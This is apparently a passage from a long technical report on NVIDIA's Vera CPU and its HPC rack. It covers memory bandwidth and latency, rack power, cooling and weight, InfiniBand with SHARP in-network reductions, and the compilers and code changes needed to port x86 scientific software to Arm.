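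At 3.6 GHz, arithmetic limits a program on Vera only if it performs more than about 7 operations per byte moved, or 56 per 8-byte number. Turin has more arithmetic capacity and less bandwidth, so at the same clock speed, with 32 operations per cycle on each core, the threshold would be about 33 operations per byte. Under the roofline model, Vera is therefore faster for programs that perform up to about 23 operations per byte, and Turin is faster beyond that. This estimate is rough because it uses the bandwidth of one cloud server and assumes that the program uses the vector units perfectly. But it fits the Bristol results, in which Turin's clearest win was on miniBUDE, a program that hardly uses main memory.

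### Slow answers to single requests

Vera has high memory bandwidth but also high latency. In the pointer-chasing test, it was the slowest of the four chips for arrays above 512 MiB.

A memory system can combine high bandwidth with high latency because it works on many requests at once. Suppose a request takes 150 nanoseconds, a round number for illustration. To sustain 1,088 GB/s, the chip needs about 163,000 bytes in transit at any moment. Processors fetch memory in 64-byte lines, so that is about 2,550 lines, or 29 per core. A loop over a grid can easily keep that many requests in progress because the prefetchers can predict which addresses come next. A core that follows a chain of pointers has only one request in progress and receives 64 bytes every 150 nanoseconds. If all 88 cores did this, they would use about 3% of the bandwidth.

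Moore and colleagues do not explain why Vera was slowest. LPDDR chips generally take longer to respond than DDR chips. Vera's memory controllers are also on separate dies, so every request has to leave the compute die. Address translation may have contributed too. The researchers used 2 MiB memory pages on all four chips to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended size for large pages on Vera is 512 MiB.

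NVIDIA, by contrast, advertises up to 40% lower peak latency than traditional CPUs. It measured latency under load, when many cores send requests at once and those requests queue. A chip with twice the bandwidth clears the queue sooner, so Vera can have higher latency than its rivals when idle but lower latency under load. A simulation that uses the whole chip to stream through large arrays is closer to NVIDIA's test. The Bristol test is a better guide for a code with few threads and unpredictable reads.

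### Address translation and the CG benchmark

The Bristol team attributed Turin's 1.22-fold lead on the larger CG problem to address translation rather than bandwidth. Linux divides memory into pages, and a core's translation table needs one entry for each page in use. The team's Vera system used a basic page size of 64 KiB.

CG repeatedly reads from a vector in irregular order. In the smaller problem, where Vera won, the vector has 75,000 numbers and fits in about ten pages. In the larger problem, it has 1.5 million numbers and covers more than 180 pages. The fastest translation table in a modern core usually holds between 50 and 100 entries, so in the larger problem, many reads would have to wait for a slower lookup. Six 2 MiB pages would cover the same vector, so larger pages might recover some of the lost speed, but the Bristol paper includes no CG run that tests this.

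Cache size is another partial explanation. The smaller vector takes 0.6 megabytes and fits in an Olympus core's second-level cache, but the larger one takes 12 megabytes and does not.

Vera recorded 94.5 times as many translation misses per operation as Turin, even though Turin's basic pages were only 4 KiB. However, Linux may have merged Turin's pages into larger ones. The researchers also note that a counter with the same name can record different hardware events on different chips. Their explanation is plausible, but the ratio does not reliably measure how much worse Vera's translation hardware is.

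### Capacity and supply

A Vera processor supports 256 GB to 1.5 TB of memory, or about 3 to 17 GB per core. The maximum is three times that of Grace. Micron (2026) announced in March that it was shipping samples of a 256 GB SOCAMM2 module. StorageNewsletter reported that eight of these modules would give a processor 2 TB, but NVIDIA's June datasheet still lists 1.5 TB as the limit.

Many grid codes are limited more by the time needed to read memory than by its capacity. At the measured bandwidth, Vera takes 1.4 seconds to read 1.5 TB once. A simulation that filled the memory and read all of it at each of a million time steps would run for more than 16 days. CXL, a standard for attaching memory over the processor's input/output lanes, can provide more memory for programs that need it. A 16-lane CXL connection carries at most 128 GB/s in each direction, about a tenth of the main-memory bandwidth,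 and uses lanes that could serve network cards or storage.

More companies are starting to supply LPDDR5X. AMD says that Micron, Samsung and SK hynix had all announced or demonstrated SOCAMM2 products by April 2026, and Wccftech reported that NVIDIA had also chosen Taiwan's Nanya to supply LPDDR5X for Vera Rubin. But research centres will compete with much larger customers for this memory. One of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks for AI has 36 Vera processors and can hold 54 TB of LPDDR5X, and AMD will need SOCAMM2 modules for Verano.

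There is less evidence on price. AMD cites affordability as one reason it expects DDR5 modules to remain the standard for general-purpose servers, which suggests that LPDDR5X modules cost more for now. Without a price for the HPC rack, buyers cannot tell how much of its cost is memory or how much they would save by choosing less than the maximum memory.

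## What is in the rack

The HPC rack holds about as much memory as its processors support. NVIDIA lists approximately 300 TB for 192 CPUs, or 1.56 TB each, slightly more than the 1.5 TB that one Vera supports. The difference is probably due to rounding, since eight modules of 192 GB come to 1,536 GB per CPU, or 295 TB for the rack. NVIDIA houses the processors in a cabinet it developed for GPUs, and the cabinet can probably supply far more power and cooling than 192 CPUs need.

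### Trays and totals

The processors sit in trays one rack unit (1U, about 44 mm) high. Each tray has eight Vera CPUs, solid-state drives and management hardware, so the rack needs 24 trays. The 256-CPU rack also has eight CPUs per tray, so it needs 32 trays. The bandwidth and power figures below are multiples of the figures for one CPU.

| | One HPC tray | HPC rack | 256-CPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
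| CPUs | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| Cores | 704 | 16,896 | 22,528 |
| Threads | 1,408 | 33,792 | 45,056 |
| Memory | about 12 TB | about 300 TB | up to 400 TB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 9.8 TB/s | 236 TB/s | 315 TB/s |
| CPU power at 450 W each | 3.6 kW | 86 kW | 115 kW |

NVIDIA rounds its bandwidth totals down. Its figure of more than 200 TB/s for the HPC rack is close to what programs might get in practice. The Bristol researchers measured 1,088 GB/s on one Vera, and 192 of them would deliver 209 TB/s at that rate.

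A program reaches that total only if every CPU works on data in its own memory. In the 256-CPU rack, a tray holds up to four nodes, or two CPUs per node. NVLink-C2C, a direct link that NVIDIA rates at up to 1.8 TB/s, joins the two. It connects only adjacent chips, as ServeTheHome points out, so data for any other node has to cross the network. If the HPC trays have the same layout, their rack is a cluster of 96 nodes, each with 176 cores and about 3 TB of memory.

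The rack also has 1 petabyte of storage, or about 42 TB per tray, enough for three copies of everything in memory. A simulation can write its regular saves to drives in the same tray without sending them over the network. At an assumed write speed of 20 GB per second, saving a tray's full 12 TB of memory would take about ten minutes, though most programs save much less. Each save would still need a second copy outside the tray, because if the tray fails, its drives are out of reach until someone repairs it.

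The rack is not especially dense by core count. heise describes a water-cooled Supermicro system that fits 160 x86 processors into 40 rack units. With AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, that system has 30,720 cores, 82% more than the HPC rack. At up to 500 watts each, its processors draw as much as 80 kW, close to the 86 kW of the 192 Veras. heise gives 75 kW, slightly less than its own numbers imply. But with the DDR5 memory described in the previous section, the 160 EPYCs have a combined peak bandwidth of about 98 TB/s, well under half of the HPC rack's. HPE's cabinet, with up to 640 Veras, exceeds both systems in cores and bandwidth.

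### Power

Buyers can configure each Vera to use between 250 and 450 watts, so the 192 CPUs together use 48 to 86 kW. The 450-watt setting matches the limit in the Bristol tests. Memory may add about 8 kW, based on NVIDIA's upper figure of 40 watts per CPU. Network hardware, drives and losses in power conversion add more.

ServeTheHome reported that NVIDIA had not disclosed the power requirements of the 256-CPU HPC rack. The closest figure from a server maker is for the NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs whose chassis, power distribution and cooling parts the HPC rack reuses. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling sized for 227 kW per rack. That is the heat the cooling can remove from a rack full of GPUs, so it is a poor estimate of the power a CPU rack draws. If everything other than the processors adds 20 to 30% to their 86 kW, the HPC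 rack draws about 104 to 112 kW. A centre could use 110 kW for early planning, but would need a measured figure before ordering electrical work. At 110 kW, a rack running all year would use about 960 megawatt-hours.

Limiting all 192 CPUs to 250 watts each would save up to 38 kW and lower the electricity bill, and a memory-bound program might lose little speed. Centres would have to test this on their own codes, because a lower limit could also slow the circuits that carry data across the chip.

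Power shelves convert the supply to low-voltage direct current, and a busbar (a thick metal conductor at the back of the rack) carries it to the trays. NVIDIA lists liquid-cooled busbars for up to 5,000 amperes in its description of the current MGX rack design. That is 250 kW at about 50 volts, a common level in such racks. The HPC rack would need less than half that current.

Supermicro's 256-CPU rack can run on ordinary alternating current or on 800-volt direct current from a separate power cabinet, according to Hartware's *Supermicro präsentiert flüssigkeitsgekühltes NVIDIA Vera CPU-Rack mit 256 CPUs für Agentic AI* (2026). The cabinet can hold batteries in place of a conventional uninterruptible power supply. Supermicro says the direct-current option saves floor space and lowers costs. Backup power is valuable for simulation because even a brief interruption would send a job back to its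 last save. Supermicro will also sell the HPC rack, which will probably have similar power options because the two racks share parts.

### Cooling

Air can usually cool only a few tens of kilowatts per rack, because it carries little heat. Water carries roughly 3,500 times as much per litre for the same rise in temperature. Pumps have to move about 160 litres of water per minute to remove 110 kW if the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the rack. The water circulates in a closed loop, so it is reused continuously.

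The coolant picks up heat in the cold plates and leaves through pipes at the back of the rack. It then flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second loop of water, which carries it out of the building. The two loops stay separate, so dirt from the building's pipes cannot clog the narrow channels in the cold plates. NVIDIA expects many customers to fill the rack's loop with de-ionized water or a mixture containing propylene glycol, which it says can last up to ten years.

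Many centres may be able to do without chillers, the refrigeration machines that produce cold water. NVIDIA designed all its MGX racks for coolant that enters at up to 45 °C. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so each stage of cooling must be a few degrees cooler than the one before. In NVIDIA's example, the outer loop delivers water at 41 °C to the CDU, which supplies the rack at 45 °C. Outdoor fans and radiators can cool water to 41 °C if the air is somewhat cooler than that. This method, called dry cooling, evaporates no water. Tom's Hardware gives an outdoor limit of 100 °F, or about 38 °C, for the related GPU trays at full performance. Summer temperatures in Texas and Virginia exceed that limit, so centres there need a backup or have to run at lower power on the hottest days.

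The plumbing therefore matters more than the water supply. Supermicro sells CDUs that handle up to 1.8 megawatts each, enough for about 16 racks at 110 kW. A fault in one could stop all of those racks, but Supermicro's layout for mixed rows of GPU and Vera racks includes redundant units. The layout also has rear-door heat exchangers to remove heat from the air, so a room of liquid-cooled racks may still need some air cooling.

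A centre without liquid cooling has to build these loops first. For the NVL72, Supermicro also offers a side cabinet that transfers heat from the coolant to the room's air, but the room's air conditioning must remove that heat. Such a centre may do better with Supermicro's air-cooled 1U and 2U Vera servers, which need more floor space for the same number of CPUs.

### Weight, repairs and shared parts

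NVIDIA says an NVL72 weighs roughly 4,000 pounds, or 1,800 kg. If the cabinet is 0.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep, typical rack dimensions, that is about 2,500 kg per square metre, more than many older raised floors can bear. The HPC rack may weigh less without the GPUs, but the NVL72 is a sensible guide until manufacturers publish a weight. The route from the loading dock must also support the load. ServerNews' *Supermicro представила стойку с 256 процессорами NVIDIA Vera на жидкостном охлаждении* (2026) reports that Supermicro has introduced cabinets rated for static loads of up to 2,500 kg, but that rating applies only to the cabinet, so the centre still has to check the floor.

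MGX is NVIDIA's modular reference design, which other manufacturers use to build compatible machines. NVIDIA lists the frame, power shelves, coolant pipes, tray handles and trays that catch leaks among the parts common to its MGX racks. A centre that already operates NVL72 racks can place an HPC rack in the same row, connect it to the same cooling loop and keep one stock of spares for both. NVIDIA says that its 256-CPU rack fits the same planning limits as the NVL72. This compatibility is less useful to a centre that has only run air-cooled CPUs.

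The shared parts also have a track record, because manufacturers have built racks of this family in volume since 2024. But some parts of the HPC trays are new. An NVL72 compute tray holds two Vera CPUs and four GPUs, while an HPC tray holds eight CPUs, so its circuit boards and cold plate layout must be different. Their reliability won't be known until early customers have used them.

To repair a tray, a technician disconnects it from the coolant through quick couplings, which close as they separate, and slides it out. The other 23 trays can keep running. Because each 1U tray holds eight CPUs, one fault can take all eight offline during the repair, and if the tray has four nodes, three of them may be healthy. Those eight CPUs are only about 4% of the rack, but a centre that wants to run jobs across all 192 has to wait for the repair or keep spare nodes in another rack.

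### Why 192 CPUs and not 256

Power and cooling probably don't explain the lower count. Even 256 CPUs at 450 watts each would draw 115 kW, about half of what Supermicro's NVL72 cooling can remove. A more likely reason is space for the network, since leaving out eight trays frees eight rack units.

The 256-CPU rack is 48 units tall and has its Ethernet switches in 1U trays in the middle. A spine of copper cables at the back connects them to the compute trays. NVIDIA describes two kinds of spine for racks of this type, one for Spectrum-X Ethernet and one for direct links between AI inference chips. Neither carries InfiniBand, although NVIDIA supports InfiniBand elsewhere in the MGX family. The HPC rack would therefore need a new spine or separate cabling, and its switches may take up some of the freed space.

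The two racks also differ in memory per CPU. The 256-CPU rack can hold up to 400 TB, but NVIDIA recommends 200 TB, or about 0.8 TB per CPU. The HPC rack has nearly twice that per CPU and 50% more than the recommended total. The extra memory per CPU suits large grids better than small sandboxes, which often need only a few gigabytes each, but it probably also makes the HPC rack more expensive per CPU.

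For a program that hardly communicates, the 256-CPU rack should be a third faster than the 192-CPU HPC rack, because it has a third more cores and memory bandwidth. The HPC rack has to make up that difference by exchanging data faster. Suppose a simulation on the larger rack spends 60 seconds computing and 40 seconds communicating. On the HPC rack, computing would take 80 seconds, so communication would have to take 20 seconds for the total to be the same. If the simulation instead spent 75 seconds computing and 25 seconds communicating on the larger rack, computing alone would take 100 seconds on the HPC rack, which could match the larger rack only if communication took no time.

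This comparison is between single racks. A centre that needs 768 CPUs can buy either four HPC racks or three of the larger kind. If it chooses InfiniBand, it has one more cabinet to house and connect, and the total price may differ.

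## How the network joins the processors

A weather model that uses the whole HPC rack runs on 16,896 cores, probably divided among 96 nodes that exchange data over a network. NVIDIA chose its Quantum-X800 InfiniBand for the network, along with SHARP, which lets the switches add up numbers as the data passes through them.

### Two kinds of traffic

Processes with neighbouring blocks exchange edge values at every time step. If each core has a block of a million cells, a node with 176 cores has as many cells as a cube about 560 cells on a side, with 1.9 million values at its surface. For a single variable such as temperature, the node must send and receive about 15 megabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes 0.3 milliseconds, or 0.15 at 800 Gb/s.

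Two Veras need about 0.65 milliseconds to read the same variable once from main memory, at the bandwidth Moore and colleagues measured. Most programs read each variable several times per step. They can also compute the interior of a block while its edge values are travelling, so if the link is fast, much of the exchange can happen without lengthening the step.

Many codes also solve a large system of equations at each time step, for example to find the pressure everywhere in a fluid. An iterative solver starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. In the conjugate gradient method, which the CG benchmark uses, each iteration needs at least two sums over the whole grid. Every process adds up its own part of the grid, and an allreduce combines these partial sums. The message is only 8 bytes, but no process can continue without the total. A solver that takes 400 iterations per time step needs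 at least 800 of these sums.

### Quantum-X800 InfiniBand

In an InfiniBand cluster, each node has one or more network adapters, and cables run from the adapters to switches. The adapters use remote direct memory access (RDMA). The sender's adapter reads the data straight from memory, and the receiver's adapter writes it straight into the other node's memory. Neither operating system has to copy the data, and the cores can keep computing meanwhile. *Designing In-Network Computing Aware Reduction Collectives in MPI* (Ramesh and Panda, 2024) lists a form of Ethernet and HPE's Slingshot network as RDMA-capable too.

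The larger Quantum-X800 switches are 4U high and have 144 ports of 800 Gb/s each. According to NVIDIA, two layers of them can connect up to 10,368 adapters. Each lower-layer switch uses 72 ports for adapters and 72 for links to the upper layer, so the maximum requires 144 lower-layer switches. Any adapter can reach any other through at most three switches. NVIDIA pairs the switches with its ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 adapters. The platform also has adaptive routing, which steers traffic around busy links.

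NVIDIA's description of the HPC rack doesn't give the number of links per CPU. With one link for each two-CPU node, all 96 nodes would fit on one switch, leaving 48 ports for connections to other racks. One link per CPU would take 192 ports, which would require at least two switches. Two 4U switches would exactly fill the eight rack units that NVIDIA freed by leaving out eight trays, though that may be a coincidence. Buyers should ask for the number of links, because it determines whether a node can send 100 or 200 gigabytes per second.

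Horizon, the new supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), gives some idea of the network speed a large Vera customer considers enough. *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Stanzione, 2026) lists 4,750 nodes with two Veras each on 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. TACC says the network is Quantum-2, the generation before Quantum-X800, while Dell Technologies, which supplies the servers, says it is Quantum-X800. TACC's version is more likely to be right for the Vera nodes, because TACC runs the machine and 400 Gb/s is the speed of a Quantum-2 port.

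### An allreduce in software

Recursive doubling is a common way to do an allreduce without help from the switches. Suppose eight nodes, numbered 0 to 7, each hold one number. In the first round, node 0 swaps numbers with node 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 7, and each node adds the number it receives to its own. Every node now has the sum of a pair. In the second round, node 0 swaps sums with node 2, 1 with 3, 4 with 6, and 5 with 7, and each node then has the sum of four numbers. In the third round, each node swaps with the one four places away, and all eight then have the total.

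Each round doubles how many numbers the sums include, so *p* nodes need log₂(*p*) rounds:

time ≈ log₂(*p*) × (latency + message size ÷ bandwidth)

Latency here is the delay before the first byte of a message arrives. If it is 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) and each link carries 50 gigabytes per second (400 Gb/s), the 8 bytes take 0.16 nanoseconds to send, about a ten-thousandth of the latency. A sum over 128 nodes takes seven rounds, or 10.5 microseconds, and a sum over 2,048 nodes takes 11 rounds, or 16.5 microseconds. Upgrading the links to 800 Gb/s would not noticeably shorten either sum. Under these assumptions, a message has to be about 75 kilobytes long before sending its bytes takes as long as the latency.

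A node usually runs many processes, which first combine their values through shared memory. In *Scalable MPI Collectives using SHARP*, Ramesh, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues describe how the MPI library MVAPICH2-X does this. The processes on each socket add up their values, then the sockets in the node combine theirs. One process per node exchanges the node's sum over the network and passes the total back to the node's other processes in two steps. By the earlier estimate for 88 cores, adding the values within one Vera would take about half a microsecond.

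### An allreduce with SHARP

SHARP stands for Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. It came from Mellanox, the network company that NVIDIA bought in 2020. NVIDIA says the first generation was designed for scientific computing, particularly for small messages. Quantum-X800 has the fourth generation.

SHARP arranges the participating switches in a tree. Each node sends its number to a nearby switch, which adds the numbers from all its nodes and passes the sum up to the next level. The top switch adds the sums it receives and sends the total back down, and the switches below copy it to every node. Each node sends one message and receives one, however many nodes take part. The cores don't handle intermediate sums, so when the operating system briefly interrupts a core, it is less likely to delay the other nodes.

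The time estimate uses assumed delays of 0.6 microseconds between a node and its switch and 0.5 microseconds for each switch on the path. In a two-layer network, data passes through a lower switch, a top switch and another lower switch, so the trip between nodes takes 2.7 microseconds. The table applies both methods to the solver with 800 sums per time step, on the assumption that the rest of the step takes 90 milliseconds on 128 nodes and speeds up in proportion to the number of nodes.

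| | 128 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One sum, recursive doubling | 10.5 µs | 16.5 µs |
| One sum, SHARP | 2.7 µs | 2.7 µs |
| Rest of the time step | 90 ms | 5.6 ms |
| 800 sums, recursive doubling | 8.4 ms | 13.2 ms |
| 800 sums, SHARP | 2.2 ms | 2.2 ms |

On 128 nodes, SHARP shortens the step from about 98 to 92 milliseconds, or 6%. On 2,048 nodes, it cuts the step from about 19 to 8 milliseconds, so the simulation runs 2.4 times as fast. A real program would gain less, because the example leaves out edge exchanges and waiting. A single HPC rack probably has 96 nodes, so it is closer to the 128-node case. SHARP helps more when a centre joins many racks and spreads one problem thinly across them.

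### What testers have measured

Ramesh and colleagues tested SHARP in 2020 on TACC's Frontera, a cluster of dual-socket Intel nodes with 100 Gb/s adapters. With one process per node, an allreduce with SHARP took about 3 to 8 microseconds on up to 2,048 nodes. For 16-byte messages on 2,048 nodes, SHARP was 6.69 times as fast as the library's software method. Their results for the full machine of 7,861 nodes are hard to reconcile. They report a speedup of 5.1 times for 2,048-byte messages and a software time of 61 microseconds, which implies about 12 microseconds with SHARP, but they also say SHARP's time jumped to 40 microseconds.

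The formula also underestimates the software times on large machines. A 2,048-byte allreduce took 3.66 microseconds on four nodes, or 1.83 for each of two rounds. At that rate, the thirteen rounds needed for 7,861 nodes would take 24 microseconds, but the measured time was 61. In a large machine, messages pass through more switches and compete with other traffic, and the library may have used a different algorithm at that size.

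SHARP's advantage shrank as the researchers ran more processes on each node. On 1,024 nodes, SHARP was 9 times as fast as software with one process per node, 4 times as fast with two and twice as fast with 16. The 9-fold figure is higher than the maximum of 6.69 the paper reports for 16-byte messages, so the trend is more reliable than the exact ratios. SHARP speeds up only the step between nodes, and with more processes the steps inside each node take a larger share of the time. A two-socket Vera node running one process per core would run 176 processes. Vera's short delays between cores should help, but the Frontera results don't justify expecting a sixfold gain with that many processes per node.

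More recently, Microsoft Azure found that the third generation of SHARP cut allreduce latency nearly tenfold, according to NVIDIA. That figure, too, covers only the allreduce operation, and whole programs gain far less. For example, a version of SHARP designed for larger messages improved the performance of DL_POLY, a molecular dynamics program, by at most 4% on a 200 Gb/s InfiniBand system.

Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Collective Operations*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of AI training. Adding up 8 gibibytes of data from every processor takes 352 milliseconds with a good software method and 151 milliseconds with the switches' help. If this step takes 20% of training time, the whole run speeds up by only 11%. They advise readers to be suspicious of anyone who claims a tenfold gain for a whole application, but they consider even a 5% speedup worthwhile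 because the network typically costs less than a fifth of the system.

### Where SHARP helps little

The switches can save time only when there is data to combine. In an edge exchange, each message carries different data to a different neighbour, so SHARP does not help, though link speed still matters. The same is true of an all-to-all exchange, in which every process sends separate data to every other process. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms need this exchange when they run across many nodes. GROMACS, for example, uses such transforms to calculate electrical forces between distant atoms.

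Uneven work can also outweigh the benefit. If one process has a storm in its block and needs an extra millisecond, all the others wait for it at the next allreduce. Under the assumptions above, SHARP would save 8 to 14 microseconds on that step, about 1% of the delay. Performance tools often record the wait as time spent in allreduce, which can make the network look slow when the problem is how the program divides its work. A centre should check for this before paying for a faster network.

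Switches also have limited room for SHARP's trees. Hoefler and colleagues explain that each group of processes that sums values together needs a tree, and that the system must build and remove trees as jobs start and end on changing sets of nodes. A program that sums separately over many rows and columns of its grid could use up a switch's capacity, especially on a machine with many users. The switches also hold partial sums during an operation, so a switch failure can interrupt it. Software methods can route around the failure, with some delay.

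### The order of addition

Adding the same numbers in a different order, as can happen when code is ported to GPUs, can change the rounded total. In double precision, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

Recursive doubling adds numbers in an order set by how the processes are numbered, so a second run with the same arrangement of processes uses the same order, even if the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to nodes) picks different nodes. SHARP's tree depends on which switches the nodes are attached to, so a different set of nodes can change the order and slightly change the result.

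Guaranteeing the same tree from one job to the next is an open research problem, according to Hoefler and colleagues, and may be impossible for some placements. Special summation methods can give identical results whatever the order of addition, but they can double the data and the arithmetic, which could cancel the saving from SHARP. Programmers can turn SHARP off when testing whether a change to the code has changed any digit of the results.

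### Slingshot and Ethernet

HPE's Slingshot network also has arithmetic hardware in its switches. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of computing inside networks, says this hardware is meant to speed up one-sided operations, in which a process changes a value in another node's memory without that node's program taking part. The survey says SHARP carries out whole allreduces. Slingshot would therefore be at a disadvantage for a solver that needs hundreds of small sums per step, and less so for a code whose communication is mostly edge exchanges. HPE customers can combine Vera and SHARP without buying NVIDIA's HPC rack, because the Cray GX5000 supercomputer accepts both Vera blades and Quantum-X800.

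NVIDIA uses its Spectrum-X Ethernet in the 256-CPU rack. A separate industry group is developing Ultra Ethernet, a version of Ethernet for AI and HPC, and plans to let switches perform operations such as allreduce. Many of Hoefler's co-authors belong to the group, and several work for AMD, Broadcom or HPE, which compete with NVIDIA. They have a commercial reason to play down SHARP, but they also intend to build something similar, so their account of its difficulties is more credible. They expect adoption to be slow.

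### Results from more than one node

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for applications running across several Vera nodes. Moore and colleagues ran most of their scientific applications with one MPI process per core, but all 88 processes were on the same chip, so their messages never reached a network. Their results help predict how fast each node will compute, but not how well a simulation will scale from one node to a hundred.

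The first such results may come from Horizon, which opened to early users on 17 November, according to TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026). In *Horizon*, Stanzione (2026) told the MVAPICH library's developers and users in August that it is part of the software on all of TACC's Intel, AMD and NVIDIA systems. Ramesh and colleagues used MVAPICH on Frontera, so researchers could repeat those tests on thousands of Vera nodes. If those nodes use Quantum-2, the tests would show how Vera scales on the previous generation of InfiniBand. Measurements of the HPC rack's own network will probably have to wait for the first deliveries in early 2027.

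## Compilers, libraries and moving code from x86

A program compiled for an Intel or AMD processor cannot run directly on Vera, because it contains x86 instructions and Vera's cores execute Arm ones. It has to be recompiled, and every library it uses must also be available for Arm. Programs that already run on other Arm servers are easier to move, since NVIDIA describes Vera's Olympus cores as fully compatible with version 9.2 of the Arm instruction set and with existing Arm programs, containers and operating systems. These programs may still run below full speed if they were built with older compilers and libraries, which aren't optimized for the new core.

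Some centres have already done much of this work for earlier Arm machines. According to Moore and colleagues, four of the top ten supercomputers supported the Arm instruction set in June 2026, and two of them used NVIDIA's Grace.

### Changes to the code

Most simulation codes are written in Fortran, C or C++, and standard code in these languages usually compiles for Arm with few changes. The build scripts often need more work because many contain options for Intel's compiler, which does not produce Arm code.

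A few differences can cause trouble even after a program compiles. On Linux, C's `char` type normally holds values from −128 to 127 on x86 but from 0 to 255 on Arm, so a test for a negative value can silently stop working. The `long double` type has 80 bits on x86 and runs directly in hardware. On 64-bit Arm Linux it has 128 bits and runs in software, which is many times slower. Compilers may also fuse multiplications and additions differently on the two platforms, which changes the rounding, so scientists still have to validate the results.

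Code in which threads signal each other through ordinary shared variables needs the most careful checking. Suppose one thread writes a result and then sets a flag, while another waits for the flag and then reads the result. An x86 processor makes the two writes visible to other cores in order, but an Arm processor may make the flag visible first, so the second thread can read an old value. OpenMP (a standard for running loops on many threads), MPI and the atomic operations in C and C++ prevent this when used correctly. A flag kept in an ordinary variable can work on x86 for years and then fail occasionally on Arm.

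Hand-written vector code takes more work to port. Programmers write it with intrinsics, functions that each correspond to roughly one machine instruction. Directly translating code for Intel's 512-bit vectors into NEON, Arm's older vector instruction set, takes four instructions for each Intel one. Some operations that rearrange numbers within a wide vector have no simple NEON equivalent. A team can translate the code or replace it with a plain loop for the compiler to vectorize. Large projects often keep a separate version for each type of processor behind a common interface.

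Libraries are easier to replace if the program uses standard interfaces. Intel's Math Kernel Library runs only on x86, but many of its routines follow BLAS, a standard set of vector and matrix operations, and LAPACK, which solves systems of equations. A program that uses only those routines can switch to an Arm library without source changes, but calls to Intel's own extensions need new code.

Only the vendor can make an Arm version of a commercial package sold without source code. NVIDIA has tested two chip-design packages on Vera, Cadence's Jasper and Synopsys's VCS, and is still tuning them with both companies. A centre that depends on a licensed engineering program needs a similar commitment from its vendor, or it will have to keep some x86 nodes. Users can build some closed-source programs themselves, however. The Bristol team did this for Vera with CASTEP, a closed-source materials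 program that is free for academic use.

### Compilers and Spack

The two main open-source compiler families, GCC and LLVM, both support Olympus. In GCC, the option `-mcpu=olympus` sets which instructions the compiler may use and which core it tunes for. *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (Larabel, 2026) lists GCC 16.1 or LLVM's Clang 21 as the minimum for programs optimized for Olympus. However, Moore and colleagues used the option with GCC 15.3.0, so at least one GCC 15 release also has it.

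A compiler can support a processor by name before it has the processor's scheduling model, which lists how long each instruction takes and which pipelines can run it. LLVM 22 added one for Olympus, according to the blog Portal Linux Ferramentas (2025). The model may have little effect on speed, because Olympus reorders instructions as it runs them. Whether the compiler vectorizes a loop usually matters more.

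Incomplete tuning affects x86 chips too. GCC's `-march=native` option, which is supposed to tailor code to the machine compiling it, produced the 256-bit instructions that slowed Granite Rapids on miniBUDE. Another GCC option requests 512-bit vectors, so Intel's poor result on that program is partly due to a compiler setting.

Many centres build their software with Spack, a package manager that downloads a program's source, works out which libraries it needs and compiles them all. A component called archspec identifies the processor and selects the compiler options. Moore and colleagues used Spack 1.1 and had to patch archspec to add Vera and to identify Turin correctly. Archspec had no entry for Granite Rapids, so Spack built for Sapphire Rapids, an earlier Xeon generation. The researchers note that Spack's default builds are not the fastest possible on any of the chips.

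NVIDIA's HPC SDK includes its own Fortran, C and C++ compilers, called nvfortran, nvc and nvc++. According to *HPC SDK Release Notes, Release 26.5*, they support server-class Arm processors as well as x86 and work with GCC's C and C++ libraries. A team can therefore compile some parts of a C++ program with nvc++ and others with GCC. Fortran is less flexible, because the module files that describe a library to other code generally work only with the compiler that made them. NVIDIA adds tuning targets for particular chips over time, and *HPC SDK Release Notes, Release 25.11* lists two new ones for Arm processors. Vera users should check that their version has a target for Vera's Olympus cores and not only for Arm in general.

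The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's experience with Grace suggests testing several compilers. *MareNostrum5's Graceful Landing* (Trimmel and Banchelli, 2025) compares GCC, LLVM, Arm's compiler and NVIDIA's. GCC and NVIDIA's compiler gave higher memory bandwidth than the other two, and how each compiler's runtime placed threads on cores also made a large difference. NVIDIA's compiler stopped with an internal error on OpenFOAM, while the others produced programs of similar speed.

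OpenFOAM ran well on Grace without special tuning. A node with two Grace CPUs finished the test in 3,488 seconds, compared with 5,579 for a node with two 56-core Sapphire Rapids processors. Trimmel and Banchelli still found minor bugs and inconsistencies in the Arm software. Vera users will probably benefit from fixes made for Grace since then, but support specific to Vera's Olympus cores has had less time to mature.

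### CASTEP and the matrix library

CASTEP calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Moore and colleagues profiled it and found that most of the work was in zgemm, the BLAS routine that multiplies matrices of complex numbers. They used OpenBLAS, an open-source version of BLAS, on all four processors. On Vera, OpenBLAS ran code written for Arm processors in general.

A generic matrix routine can be much slower than a tuned one because speed depends on how the routine divides the work. The multiply-and-add loop from earlier sections needs two loads for each multiply-add, which leaves most of Vera's vector units idle. A tuned routine avoids this by keeping a small tile of the result in registers, the core's fastest storage. For ordinary real numbers, a tile of 8 by 4 results fits in 16 of Arm's 32 vector registers. At each step, the core loads eight numbers from one matrix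 and four from the other, then uses these 12 numbers to perform 32 multiply-adds. The simple loop would load 64 numbers for the same work.

The best tile size depends on the number of vector units, their latency and the number of registers. The routine also divides the matrices into larger blocks that fit in each level of cache, and Vera's second-level cache is twice the size of Grace's. Settings that suit Grace may therefore be wrong for Vera.

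The test results fit this explanation. Vera's extra cores and vector units let it perform 1.83 times as many double-precision operations per cycle as Grace, but with one thread per core it ran CASTEP only 1.25 times as fast. A second thread per core then added about 14%, which would be surprising if zgemm had already kept the vector units busy. Turin also finished well behind Granite Rapids, although both have 512-bit vectors.

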